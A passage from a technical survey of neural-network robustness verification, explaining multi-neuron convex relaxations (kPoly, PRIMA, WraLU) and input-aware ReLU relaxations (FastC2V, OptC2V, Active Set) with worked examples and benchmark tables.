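To get past the single-neuron limit, a verifier needs inequalities that link several neurons. The convex hull of a whole layer would provide all of them, but computing it takes too much computation. The hull for two neurons has only four pieces, and the hull for three has eight. A verifier can compute many of these small hulls and use all their inequalities together.

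Singh and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 under the name k-ReLU, where k is the number of neurons in a group. Their verifier, kPoly, combines it with DeepPoly.

### From a group of neurons to a set of inequalities

kPoly runs DeepPoly first and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise, it does the following for a layer:

1. Divide the unstable neurons into groups of k. kPoly puts neurons with large triangles together, because separate relaxation is loosest there.
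2. Bound sums of the group's pre-activations. If these are t₁, …, tₖ, kPoly finds an upper bound for every sum a₁t₁ + … + aₖtₖ whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 and not all 0. There are 3ᵏ − 1 such sums, and each takes one backward substitution.
3. Split the region that these bounds describe into the 2ᵏ combinations of signs. In each part, every ReLU in the group is linear.
4. Compute the convex hull of the 2ᵏ parts. Each point has 2k coordinates, one for the pre-activation and one for the post-activation of each neuron.
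5. Add the inequalities that describe the hull to the network's linear program.

For a pair of neurons, step 2 produces eight bounds. Four are the ends of the two intervals, and the other four limit t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂ from above and below. In the example network, these bounds describe the diamond of reachable pairs. Step 3 cuts the diamond into four triangles, which have five corners between them, including the centre. The hull of these five points in four dimensions has five faces, which give the five inequalities that replaced the six sides of the two single-neuron triangles.

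The gain depends on step 2. Salman and colleagues proved that if the bounds on the sums cut nothing off the box of intervals, the joint hull is no tighter than the separate triangles. The ideal region would be the exact projection of all the verifier's constraints on the layer onto the group's k pre-activations, but computing it takes too long. Singh and colleagues instead used sums with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which worked best in their experiments.

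The substitute can be coarse. Suppose that t₂ always equals 3t₁ and that t₁ lies between −1 and 1. The reachable pairs form a line segment, but the only bounds on the sums that tighten the box are −2 ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ 2, and these still leave two thirds of its area. Bounding t₂ − 3t₁ would recover the segment exactly, but the coefficient 3 is not permitted.

### How the cost grows

The work for one group grows exponentially with k, and so does the number of groups to choose from while k is small. For a layer with 100 unstable neurons, the numbers are:

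| Neurons per group (k) | Possible groups | Bounds on sums per group | Sign combinations | Dimensions of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 242 | 32 | 10 |

Even the second step is impractical if a verifier uses every triple. Each triple has eight sums that involve all three of its neurons, so the verifier would need about 1.3 million backward substitutions, compared with 200 for the neurons' own intervals. It would then have to compute 161,700 hulls in six dimensions and solve a linear program that contains all their inequalities.

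kPoly avoids most of this work by using groups that do not overlap. A hundred neurons then give 50 pairs or 33 triples, but each neuron is linked to only one or two others. For larger groups, kPoly replaces the full hull with the hulls of smaller groups inside it. For example, it treats five neurons by computing the hulls of all ten triples among them. This is looser than the hull for all five neurons, but it links every pair among the five, which separate smaller groups cannot do.

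Singh and colleagues reduced the computation further on convolutional networks. They relaxed the neurons in the first layer, or the first three layers, one at a time, and on some networks they chose k to keep the total number of triples at or below 500.

### What kPoly gained

The paper first reports the volume of the box that bounds the outputs of a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015. The volume was about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples.

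These ratios look enormous partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. Taking the tenth root of each volume gives a typical width per output of 29 with separate triangles, 5.9 with pairs and 3.5 with triples. Most of the improvement came from using pairs, which takes less computation than using triples and made the bounds about five times narrower. Triples narrowed them by a further factor of 1.7.

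The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier could prove robust, with the average time per image. RefineZono is an earlier verifier that uses a solver to improve the bounds from DeepZ.

| Network | Classified correctly | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 100 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) |
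| Digits, small convolutional | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) |
| Digits, large convolutional, certified training | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, adversarial training | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) |

The times are from 2019 and are out of date, but the pattern across networks is still informative. kPoly gained most on networks with ordinary training. On the residual network, which has more than 100,000 neurons, it proved only two more images than DeepPoly, because certified training had already made separate bounds accurate. (The paper describes kPoly as faster than RefineZono on every network, but on this one it was slower.)

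Only part of kPoly's gain over DeepPoly comes from treating neurons jointly. On the fully connected networks, kPoly also solved linear programs to narrow the neurons' intervals and used the exact description of Tjeng and colleagues for the second ReLU layer. A smaller experiment on the small convolutional digit classifier gives a fairer comparison. A linear program with grouped neurons verified 35 of 100 images, while one with separate triangles verified 20 but took only 9 seconds per image.

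In the same experiment, kPoly verified 35 images when it grouped neurons by the size of their triangles and 34 when it grouped them at random, so the choice of rule made almost no difference.

### Overlapping groups

PRIMA, the successor by Müller and colleagues, uses many more groups and lets them overlap. If one group links neurons A and B and another links B and C, the linear program combines their inequalities, which links A and C indirectly. Müller and colleagues argue that many small overlapping groups can capture most of the dependencies in a layer this way.

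PRIMA sorts the neurons by how loose their separate relaxations are and divides them into sets. Within each set, it selects groups so that no two groups share more than a fixed number of neurons. If the groups are triples that may share at most one neuron, each pair of neurons occurs in at most one triple. A set of 100 neurons then gives at most 1,650 triples, about 1% of all possible triples. In one case study, PRIMA processed about 400 triples to verify a single image on the smallest network in the table above.

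With so many groups, computing each hull exactly takes too long. PRIMA instead combines two algorithms that approximate it.

### Adding one output at a time

The first algorithm, the split-bound-lift method, breaks a high-dimensional hull into a series of simpler ones. Müller and colleagues illustrate it with a region that, in the example network, corresponds to the diamond of pairs (x₃, x₄) with the added constraint x₄ ≤ 1.2. This constraint cuts off the diamond's top corner.

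1. Split the region at x₃ = 0, and then split each half at x₄ = 0. This gives four parts.
2. Add only the output x₆. In each half, x₆ equals x₄ in the upper part and 0 in the lower part. The hull of the two parts has three dimensions, x₃, x₄ and x₆. In the left half, its upper faces are 2x₆ ≤ 2 + x₃ + x₄ and x₆ ≤ 0.375(x₄ + 2). In the right half, the first of these becomes 2x₆ ≤ 2 − x₃ + x₄.
3. Add the output x₅, which is 0 throughout the left half and x₃ throughout the right half. The hull of the two halves has four dimensions.

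The expression x₃ − 2x₅ equals x₃ in the left half and −x₃ in the right half, so the two versions of the first inequality merge into 2x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ 2 + x₃ + x₄, the joint inequality for the full diamond. The other inequality is the upper side of the triangle for x₆ on its shorter interval, [−2, 1.2]. Together with the lower sides of both triangles, these two inequalities describe the hull exactly.

For three neurons, a direct calculation would have to find the hull of eight parts in six dimensions. The split-bound-lift method joins two parts at a time, computing four hulls in four dimensions, then two in five and one in six. This is faster, and it is also more precise because PRIMA's second algorithm is more accurate in fewer dimensions.

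### Approximating a hull without losing soundness

That second algorithm, the partial double description method, computes the hull of two polytopes (bounded shapes with flat faces). A polytope can be described by a list of its corners or a list of inequalities. Combining the two polytopes' lists of corners is enough to describe the hull. But the linear program needs inequalities, and converting one description into the other can take exponential time.

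PRIMA works with the duals of the polytopes. If a polytope contains the origin in its interior, its dual is the set of points y for which x·y ≤ 1 for every x in the polytope. Each corner of the polytope becomes an inequality of the dual, and each inequality becomes a corner. A larger polytope has a smaller dual, so the dual of the hull of two polytopes is the intersection of their duals.

Intervals are a one-dimensional example. The hull of [−1, 2] and [−2, 1] is [−2, 2]. The duals of the two intervals are [−1, 1/2] and [−1/2, 1]. They intersect in [−1/2, 1/2], whose dual is the hull [−2, 2].

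The standard method for intersecting polytopes adds the inequalities of one polytope to the other one at a time, and it updates the complete list of corners after every addition. Each update can square the number of corners, so the list can grow exponentially. PRIMA adds all the inequalities in one step:

1. Separate the corners of the first polytope into those that satisfy all the new inequalities and those that violate at least one.
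2. Draw a line from each corner that satisfies them strictly to each corner that violates one, and record the first point where the line meets the boundary of a new inequality.
3. Keep the recorded points and the corners that violate nothing.
4. Repeat the procedure with the two polytopes exchanged, and combine the results.
5. Remove any point that lies on no boundary except those that another point also lies on.

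This procedure can miss corners of the intersection, so the result may be too small. Taking the dual reverses the error, so the hull can be too large but never too small. If the intersection in the example came out as [−1/2, 0.4], the hull would be [−2, 2.5], which would make the verifier less precise but still sound.

The method takes polynomial time, and Müller and colleagues prove that it is exact in up to three dimensions. On the about 400 triples in their case study, the two algorithms together were on average 200 times faster than computing the exact hulls. The resulting hulls were only a few percent larger in volume than the exact ones, while separate triangles were about three times larger. The approximate hulls also had a quarter as many inequalities, which made the linear program faster to solve. On 100 images, PRIMA was eight times faster overall than with exact hulls and verified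 the same number of images.

Computing the exact convex hull for a group of four ReLUs took several minutes, while PRIMA's approximation took less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues still found it better to use the saved time for more groups than for larger ones, and they used triples in all their experiments.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The same procedure works for activations that are not piecewise linear. PRIMA splits the interval of a sigmoid or tanh neuron at one point and encloses the curve on each side between an upper and a lower line. It chooses the point that minimises the area between the lines. For max pooling, it splits the region according to which input is largest, so that the output equals that input in each part.

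Sigmoid and tanh neurons are harder to group than ReLUs. A line cannot follow their curves exactly, so their parts have some thickness, and the number of corners doubles with every output the algorithm adds. An exact hull calculation for three such neurons can take minutes, whereas PRIMA's takes 10 milliseconds. Both results are approximate, because even the exact hull includes the gaps between each curve and the lines that approximate it.

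### What PRIMA gained

According to the abstract of the 2021 preprint, PRIMA verified more of the tested images than earlier work did, by up to 14 percentage points on ReLU networks, 30 on sigmoid networks and 34 on tanh networks. The 2022 published version gives 20 points for ReLU and the same figures for the other two.

The table shows some of the preprint's ReLU results, again for the first 1,000 images, with the average time per image. The method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relaxes each ReLU together with the affine layer before it. β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on a GPU. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of robust images.

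| Network | kPoly | Tjandraatmadja and colleagues | β-CROWN | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 100 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | – | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | – | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 462 (26 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 459 (346 s) | – | 493 (164 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |

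PRIMA verified more images than kPoly on every network, and the gain was again largest on networks with ordinary training. But on the 9 × 200 network, up to 287 images that may be robust remained unproved. The table compares precision more reliably than speed, because kPoly's times come from its 2019 paper and were measured on different processors, and PRIMA used a GPU for part of the work on convolutional networks.

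Neither PRIMA nor β-CROWN is clearly better. The preprint's figure of 14% comes from a CIFAR-10 classifier with partly adversarial training, on which PRIMA verified 57 of 100 images and β-CROWN verified 43. On a larger classifier in the same test, β-CROWN verified 46 and PRIMA verified 43. These results are several years old, and later verifiers combine the two approaches by using multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound.

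Müller and colleagues tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks that classify digits, using 100 images for each. DeepPoly verified between 16 and 43 images per network, in a second or less per image. PRIMA verified between 30 and 73, in 28 to 336 seconds. The largest gain on a sigmoid network was from 43 to 73 images, and the largest on a tanh network was from 18 to 52.

These gains overstate the effect of grouping. The researchers chose values of ε at which DeepPoly verified fewer than half of the images, which left a lot of room for improvement. On fully connected networks, PRIMA also used linear programs to narrow each neuron's interval. The experiment did not include tuned bounding lines or a linear program with separate relaxations, either of which would have been a stronger baseline than DeepPoly.

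PRIMA also handled a much larger network, which has 107,032 neurons and predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. When every pixel value could change by up to 2/255, the range of angles that the verifier could not rule out averaged 19.6° with DeepPoly's bounds and 16.5° with PRIMA's. At 1/255, PRIMA lowered the certified limit on the average error only from 10.35° to 10.17°, while increasing the time per image from 1.55 to 130 seconds.

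### Faster and tighter hulls

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) later improved the hull calculation by introducing WraLU, which uses the shape of the ReLU instead of a general hull algorithm. Like PRIMA, WraLU adds one output at a time.

Adding the output x₅ to the earlier diamond with its top corner cut off gives a graph that looks like a sheet of paper folded along x₃ = 0. One side lies flat at x₅ = 0, and the other rises along x₅ = x₃. Because the ReLU is convex, these two sides are the lower faces of the hull, so WraLU only has to find the upper ones.

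An upper face can meet the sheet along one of its outer edges. A plane is fixed by an edge and one more corner, so WraLU tries each outer edge with each corner and keeps the planes that have the whole sheet on one side. In the example, this gives nine different planes, of which five pass the test. Two of these are the lower faces. The other three give the inequalities

- 2x₅ ≤ 2 + x₃ + x₄
- 2x₅ ≤ 2 + x₃ − x₄
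- x₄ ≤ 1.2

and complete the hull, here exactly. WraLU then takes this shape as its input and adds x₆ in the same way. In more dimensions the result is only an approximation, but the number of upper faces never exceeds the number of outer edges, which keeps the linear program small.

On randomly generated regions with two to four neurons, WraLU was up to 30 times faster than PRIMA's algorithms and produced up to 30% fewer inequalities. Its hulls were tighter, at 0.4 to 0.7 times the size of PRIMA's. It could handle up to eight neurons together in under 10 seconds.

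When Ma and colleagues built WraLU's tighter hulls into PRIMA, the verifier took up to 50% less time but verified about the same number of images. A likely reason is that PRIMA's hulls were already within a few percent of exact for triples of neurons from a real network, so tests on random regions overstate how much precision there was to gain.

Smooth activations left more room for improvement. WraAct, a 2025 successor to WraLU, extends the approach to sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. According to *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, it was on average 400 times faster and 150 times more precise than PRIMA's hull algorithms on such functions, with half as many constraints. On a benchmark of 100 images, a verifier using WraAct verified more than 40, compared with fewer than 10 using single-neuron bounds. WraAct also verified up to 20 more images than PRIMA.

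### Treating only a few neurons jointly

Once the hulls are fast to compute, solving the linear program becomes the slowest step. Müller and colleagues identified their solver, which ran on an ordinary processor, as PRIMA's main bottleneck. Shmuel and Katz reduce the number of groups with a partial multi-neuron relaxation, which links only two or three neurons at a time and bounds each remaining neuron separately.

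The method selects these neurons with an adapted splitting rule, which gives each unstable neuron a score. The rule fixes the neuron in each of its phases in turn and computes linear bounds on the network's output. The score is roughly the average width of the output range that these bounds allow. The method then picks the layer with the highest total score and takes its two or three highest-scoring neurons. It can repeat the whole process up to ten times.

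The method fixes the left-hand side of each inequality in advance and then looks for the smallest valid right-hand side, without computing a convex hull. The left-hand side is a sum of terms y − sx, one per neuron, each with coefficient −1, 0 or 1, where s is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower bounding line. Excluding sums with fewer than two nonzero terms, d neurons have 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, which gives 4 for a pair, 20 for a triple and 72 for a group of four. Shmuel and Katz stop at three because of this growth.

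For each combination, the method bounds the sum separately in every combination of phases and uses the largest of these bounds as the right-hand side. The upper lines in the example network both have slope 1/2, so one of the sums for x₅ and x₆ is

(x₅ − x₃/2) + (x₆ − x₄/2).

In the four phase combinations, this equals x₁, x₂, −x₂ and −x₁. None of these can exceed 1, so the sum is at most 1, which is the same joint inequality. In a deeper network, the method bounds each case by optimising over a relaxation of the whole network. It can therefore use dependencies that kPoly's sums of pre-activations would miss, but each inequality takes longer to compute.

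Marabou used these inequalities only for its initial bounds, because repeating the method after every split would have taken too long. The rise from 202 to 301 solved queries mentioned earlier is an increase of 49%. The table breaks down the results by network and gives the average time per solved query. The last column is for a variant that Shmuel and Katz wrote for comparison, which groups consecutive unstable neurons in every layer.

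| Digit classifier | Queries | DeepPoly only | A few chosen neurons | Groups in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
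| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero.)

Of the 99 additional queries, 65 come from one network, the eight-layer leaky ReLU classifier. The evidence is also narrower than the total of 344 queries suggests, because the 36 queries for each of the last four networks all concern the same test image, with changes of four different sizes. All six networks are small and fully connected, with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, and none uses only ordinary ReLUs.

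The average time fell by 17%, from 751 to 619 seconds, but these averages cover only the queries that each version solved. The stronger version solved more of the hard ones, which raises its average. If every unsolved query counts as 14,100 seconds, the time limit, the averages are about 6,300 and 2,300 seconds, a reduction of more than 60%.

Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with k-ReLU, PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work. Their variant with groups in every layer is a poor stand-in for PRIMA, because it runs a separate optimisation for every inequality and every phase combination, whereas PRIMA approximates the hull of a triple in milliseconds. The low numbers in the last column therefore do not show that grouping neurons throughout a network is impractical. On the network with products and softmax, the variant solved all 36 queries, seven more than the version with a few chosen neurons, but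 took more than 100 times as long per query.

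## Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

Verifiers can also get past the single-neuron limit without grouping activations, by relaxing each ReLU together with its inputs. The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone and ignores which inputs produced that number. In the example network, x₃ = x₁ + x₂ is 0 both at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, so the triangle allows x₅ = 1 at both points. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), Anderson, Huchette and colleagues still relax one ReLU at a time, but they take the convex hull over all the inputs to its weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, nearly the same team, built two verifiers on this idea in 2020.

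### The upper bounds

Let a neuron compute y = max(0, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where each input zᵢ has a known interval, so the inputs fill a box. Because the ReLU is convex, the lower boundary of the convex hull is the function itself. The hull therefore has the same lower bounds as the triangle, with y at least 0 and at least the weighted sum plus b, and differs only in its upper boundary.

For each input, let aᵢ be the end of its interval that makes wᵢzᵢ smallest and cᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends aᵢ and all others are at their high ends cᵢ. The hull of an unstable neuron has one upper inequality for each pair (I, h) in which h is an input outside I, ℓ(I) ≥ 0, and moving h to its low end as well makes the pre-activation negative:

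y ≤ Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (z_h − a_h)/(c_h − a_h), where the sum runs over the inputs i in I.

(Inputs with weight zero play no part.)

The inequality comes from raising the inputs from their low ends to their high ends one at a time, first those outside I, with h last among them, and then those in I. The output starts at 0 and stays there until h is raised, which lifts it to ℓ(I). Each input in I then adds its full wᵢ(cᵢ − aᵢ). The right-hand side of the inequality is the linear function that matches the output at every corner of the box reached along the way.

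The linear function is also at least as large as the ReLU's output everywhere else in the box. Raising an input adds more to the ReLU's output when more of the other inputs are already high. At any other corner, some of the inputs that come before a raised input in the order may still be low, so raising it adds at most as much to the ReLU's output as to the linear function. The ReLU's output is convex in the inputs, so a linear function that is at least as large at every corner of the box is at least as large throughout it.

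For x₅ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) on [−1, 1]², the low ends are −1 and the high ends are 1. With one input low and the other high, the pre-activation is 0; with both low, it is −2. There are therefore two pairs, and they give

x₅ ≤ 1 + x₁ and x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂.

The average of these is x₅ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, the upper side of the triangle, so the new bounds are at least as tight everywhere. In the same way, x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁ and x₆ ≤ 1 − x₂. Therefore

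x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ (1 + x₂) + 2(1 − x₂) = 3 − x₂ ≤ 4,

which is the exact maximum, and no constraint links x₅ to x₆.

The relaxation also removes the error in q + max(0, p − q), the network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. The upper bounds on the ReLU are now p and 1 − q, so the network's output is at most p + q and at most 1, whereas the triangle relaxation allowed values up to 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box, but their theorem does not extend to this relaxation, because the hull of a single ReLU and its inputs gives exact bounds on any linear function of the ReLU's inputs and output.

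### Too many inequalities to list

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that a neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d upper inequalities and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs out of d. The maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. A neuron reaches it if, for example, its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its weights are all 1 and its bias is −⌈d/2⌉.

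A verifier never has to list these inequalities, because it can quickly find the tightest one at any given point. Let fᵢ = (zᵢ − aᵢ)/(cᵢ − aᵢ) be the fraction of the way that input i has moved from its low end to its high end, and let u be the largest possible pre-activation. The right-hand side of each inequality is then a sum of the fᵢ with nonnegative coefficients that add up to u, where the coefficient of fᵢ is at most wᵢ(cᵢ − aᵢ). To make this sum as small as possible, the verifier goes through the inputs from the smallest fᵢ to the largest and gives each one its maximum coefficient until the total reaches u. The inputs that get their maximum form I, and the last input, which gets only what remains, is h.

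Sorting the inputs takes about n log n steps, but a method like those used to find a median can find the cut-off without a full sort, in a number of steps proportional to n. If y is no larger than the resulting bound, it satisfies every inequality in the family. Otherwise, the verifier has found the most violated inequality.

Both upper bounds on the neuron's output can be written using each input's position in its range, with 0 at the end that minimises the pre-activation and 1 at the end that maximises it. The new relaxation distributes a total weight of u among the inputs, starting with the lowest position, and gives each input at most the amount by which it can change the pre-activation. The triangle's upper side distributes the same total in proportion to those amounts, so the new relaxation is tighter where the positions differ. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the positions for x₅ are 1 and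 0, and the input at 0 can take the full weight of 2, so x₅ ≤ 0. At the centre of the box, both positions are 1/2, so the two bounds agree and x₅ can still be 1.

The gap between the triangle and the hull grows with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider an even number of inputs between −γ and γ, all with weight 1, and a point where they alternate between γ and −γ. The true output there is 0, and so is the hull's upper bound, but the triangle's upper bound is nγ/2 for n inputs. With a hundred inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle's bound is 50.

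The hull can also be written with a short list of constraints if each neuron gets its own copy of its inputs as extra variables. The number of variables then grows with the number of weights in the network. Anderson and colleagues compared the options on two small digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs each, using the commercial solver Gurobi to find exact answers at ε = 0.1. On the first network, a typical problem took 1,233 seconds with the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, 890 with copied inputs and 174 with the new inequalities, which the program added only when a solution violated them. The second network was trained to favour small weights, which left only 27% of its ReLUs unstable, and the corresponding times were 435, 1,120 and 9 seconds. The hardware and solver date from 2018, and the slower averages are too low because some problems were stopped at the 30-minute limit.

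### FastC2V and OptC2V

FastC2V (C2V stands for "Cut-to-Verify") uses the new inequalities in backward substitution. On the example network, it works as follows:

1. Substitute backwards with DeepPoly's lines. This gives x₇ ≤ 5, with the worst input at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.
2. Go forwards from that input, giving each activation the value of the line that the substitution used for it. This gives x₅ = 1 and x₆ = 2.
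3. Find the tightest inequality for each neuron at these values. For x₅ it is x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂, which allows only 0, so it replaces the old upper line. For x₆ the tightest inequality allows 2, so the old line stays.
4. Substitute backwards again. Now x₇ ≤ (1 + x₂) + 2(1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2) = 3 + x₁ ≤ 4.

A replacement line is lower at the point that prompted it but may be higher elsewhere, so FastC2V keeps the better of the two bounds. It can repeat the procedure, but the experiments used only one round.

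OptC2V computes each bound on each neuron by solving a linear program, starting with the triangle relaxation. It then adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron and solves the program again. The experiments use three rounds of this.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both on the first 1,000 images of each dataset. The table gives the number of images verified and the average time per image. They used the linear program with triangles to compute every neuron's interval as well as the final bound, so its column shows how many images the best single-neuron relaxation can verify. The upper limit is the number of images on which an attack failed.

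| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 279 (9 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 | 842 |
| Digits, 9 × 100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 223 (386 s) | 269 (19 s) | 384 (759 s) | 369 | 820 |
| Digits, 6 × 200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 344 (218 s) | 477 (25 s) | 601 (403 s) | 574 | 901 |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 | 911 |
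| Digits, small convolutional | 162 (0.9 s) | 242 (23 s) | 274 (5 s) | 436 (55 s) | 347 | 746 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 (7 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (3 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the linear program with triangles on six of the seven networks, and in much less time, even though it keeps only one upper and one lower line per neuron and needs no solver. The exception is the large convolutional classifier, which had certified training.

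OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, although it never relaxes two activations together. Their speeds are harder to compare because kPoly's times come from different processors, but on the 9 × 200 network OptC2V took almost an hour per image and kPoly took less than eight minutes. The paper reports that OptC2V takes 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the plain linear program, but its own figures give a factor of 4 on the large convolutional classifier. In these results, which are from 2020, half of the images that might be robust on the 6 × 100 network remained unproved.

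### Solving the dual on a GPU

OptC2V is slow because it solves a series of linear programs for every neuron. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the solver with two GPU algorithms. Both work on the dual problem, so the verifier has a valid bound whenever it stops. The dual is difficult to solve because it has one multiplier for every inequality.

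The first algorithm, Active Set, keeps almost all the multipliers at zero. It starts with those for the triangles and improves the bound by gradient steps. Periodically, it uses the linear-time search to find the most violated inequality at each neuron and adds a multiplier for it. In the tests that measured only the bounds, it added two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven.

Every addition takes up memory. The second algorithm, Saddle Point, avoids this growth. The multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums per layer, so the algorithm can store those sums instead of the multipliers. Each step moves towards a solution in which every neuron has at most one nonzero multiplier, so updating the sums requires only one new term per neuron. Memory use therefore grows only with the size of the network. However, the algorithm must limit the total of each neuron's multipliers,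 and a limit that is too low weakens the bound.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, 600 steps of Active Set gave better bounds on average than Gurobi did with one extra inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. De Palma and colleagues then used the bounds inside branch and bound, on 100 robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average time and the percentage of properties still undecided after an hour:

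| Bounds used at each case | 3,172 ReLUs | 6,244 ReLUs | 6,756 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, on a GPU | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Triangles or Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s, 7% | 163 s, 3% | 200 s, 2% |
| Triangles or Active Set, 600 steps | 360 s, 6% | 181 s, 3% | 148 s, 1% |
| Triangles or one extra inequality, with Gurobi | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |

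On the smallest network, 100 steps of Active Set reduced the average number of cases from 68,582 to 9,472. Each case took nearly four times as long, so the total time only halved. Increasing the steps to 1,650 made the average time rise again on all three networks. The properties also suited a tight relaxation, because the researchers who compiled them had adjusted the size of each input box to make the problem hard.

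In the rows with two kinds of bounds, the verifier uses a rule to choose, case by case, whether the tighter bound is worth the extra time. Suppose the bound for a case is −1 and each split has been raising it by about 0.1. Reaching 0 would then take an estimated ten more levels of splitting, or 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 cases. If the tighter method would raise the bound by 0.2, to −0.8, eight levels and 511 cases are enough. The tighter method is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about four times as long per case.

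### Other activations

This relaxation is less widely used in verifiers than these results might suggest. α-β-CROWN, for example, computes its basic bounds using tuned lines that depend only on the pre-activation. The optimisation researchers Carrasco and Muñoz (2024) extend the relaxation to S-shaped activations, such as the sigmoid and tanh, in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*.

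With a single input, the upper boundary of such a hull is a straight line from the left end of the curve to a point of contact, and then the curve itself. For several inputs, Carrasco and Muñoz first rescale them so that all lie between 0 and 1 and all weights are positive. The upper boundary at a given point then follows from three cases:

- If the pre-activation is past the point of contact, the boundary is the activation itself.
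- If not, scale all the inputs up by the same factor until the largest reaches 1. If the pre-activation is now at or past the point of contact, the boundary is the straight line.
- Otherwise, fix the largest input at 1 and find the boundary for the remaining inputs at the scaled point. Then interpolate between that value and the activation's value with all inputs at 0.

The third case can repeat, but it removes one input each time, so n inputs require at most n one-dimensional hulls. For a ReLU, only the third case matters, and repeating it orders the inputs by size, as the search for the lowest value does.

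In the earlier example with two sigmoid neurons, the true minimum of the output is 0.334. The best tuned lines give a lower bound of 0.307, while hulls over both inputs give 0.334. The hulls reach the true minimum because it occurs at a corner of the input box, where they are exact, and the relaxed output increases in every direction from that corner.

### Is it a single-neuron relaxation?

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use "single-neuron" in their title, and De Palma and colleagues use the same label, to mean that each inequality bounds the output of one activation. Mao and colleagues define single-neuron relaxations more narrowly, requiring each constraint to link a neuron's output only to its own pre-activation. The single-neuron limit applies only to this narrower class. The inequality x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂ falls outside it because x₂ is only one part of the pre-activation x₁ + x₂, so the relaxation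 can be tighter than the limit allows without contradicting the theorem.

Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs is not single-neuron in the strict sense, but it doesn't fit the usual meaning of "multi-neuron" either. Roth reserves that term for methods that approximate several non-linearities jointly, and Carrasco and Muñoz describe such methods and the hull over a neuron's inputs as two different approaches. The distinction is less clear in deeper layers, where a neuron's inputs are themselves the outputs of other neurons. Shmuel and Katz define a multi-neuron bound as a linear inequality that involves several activations, and their formula allows these to come from different layers. Read literally, this definition would cover most of the inequalities in OptC2V.

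### What it misses

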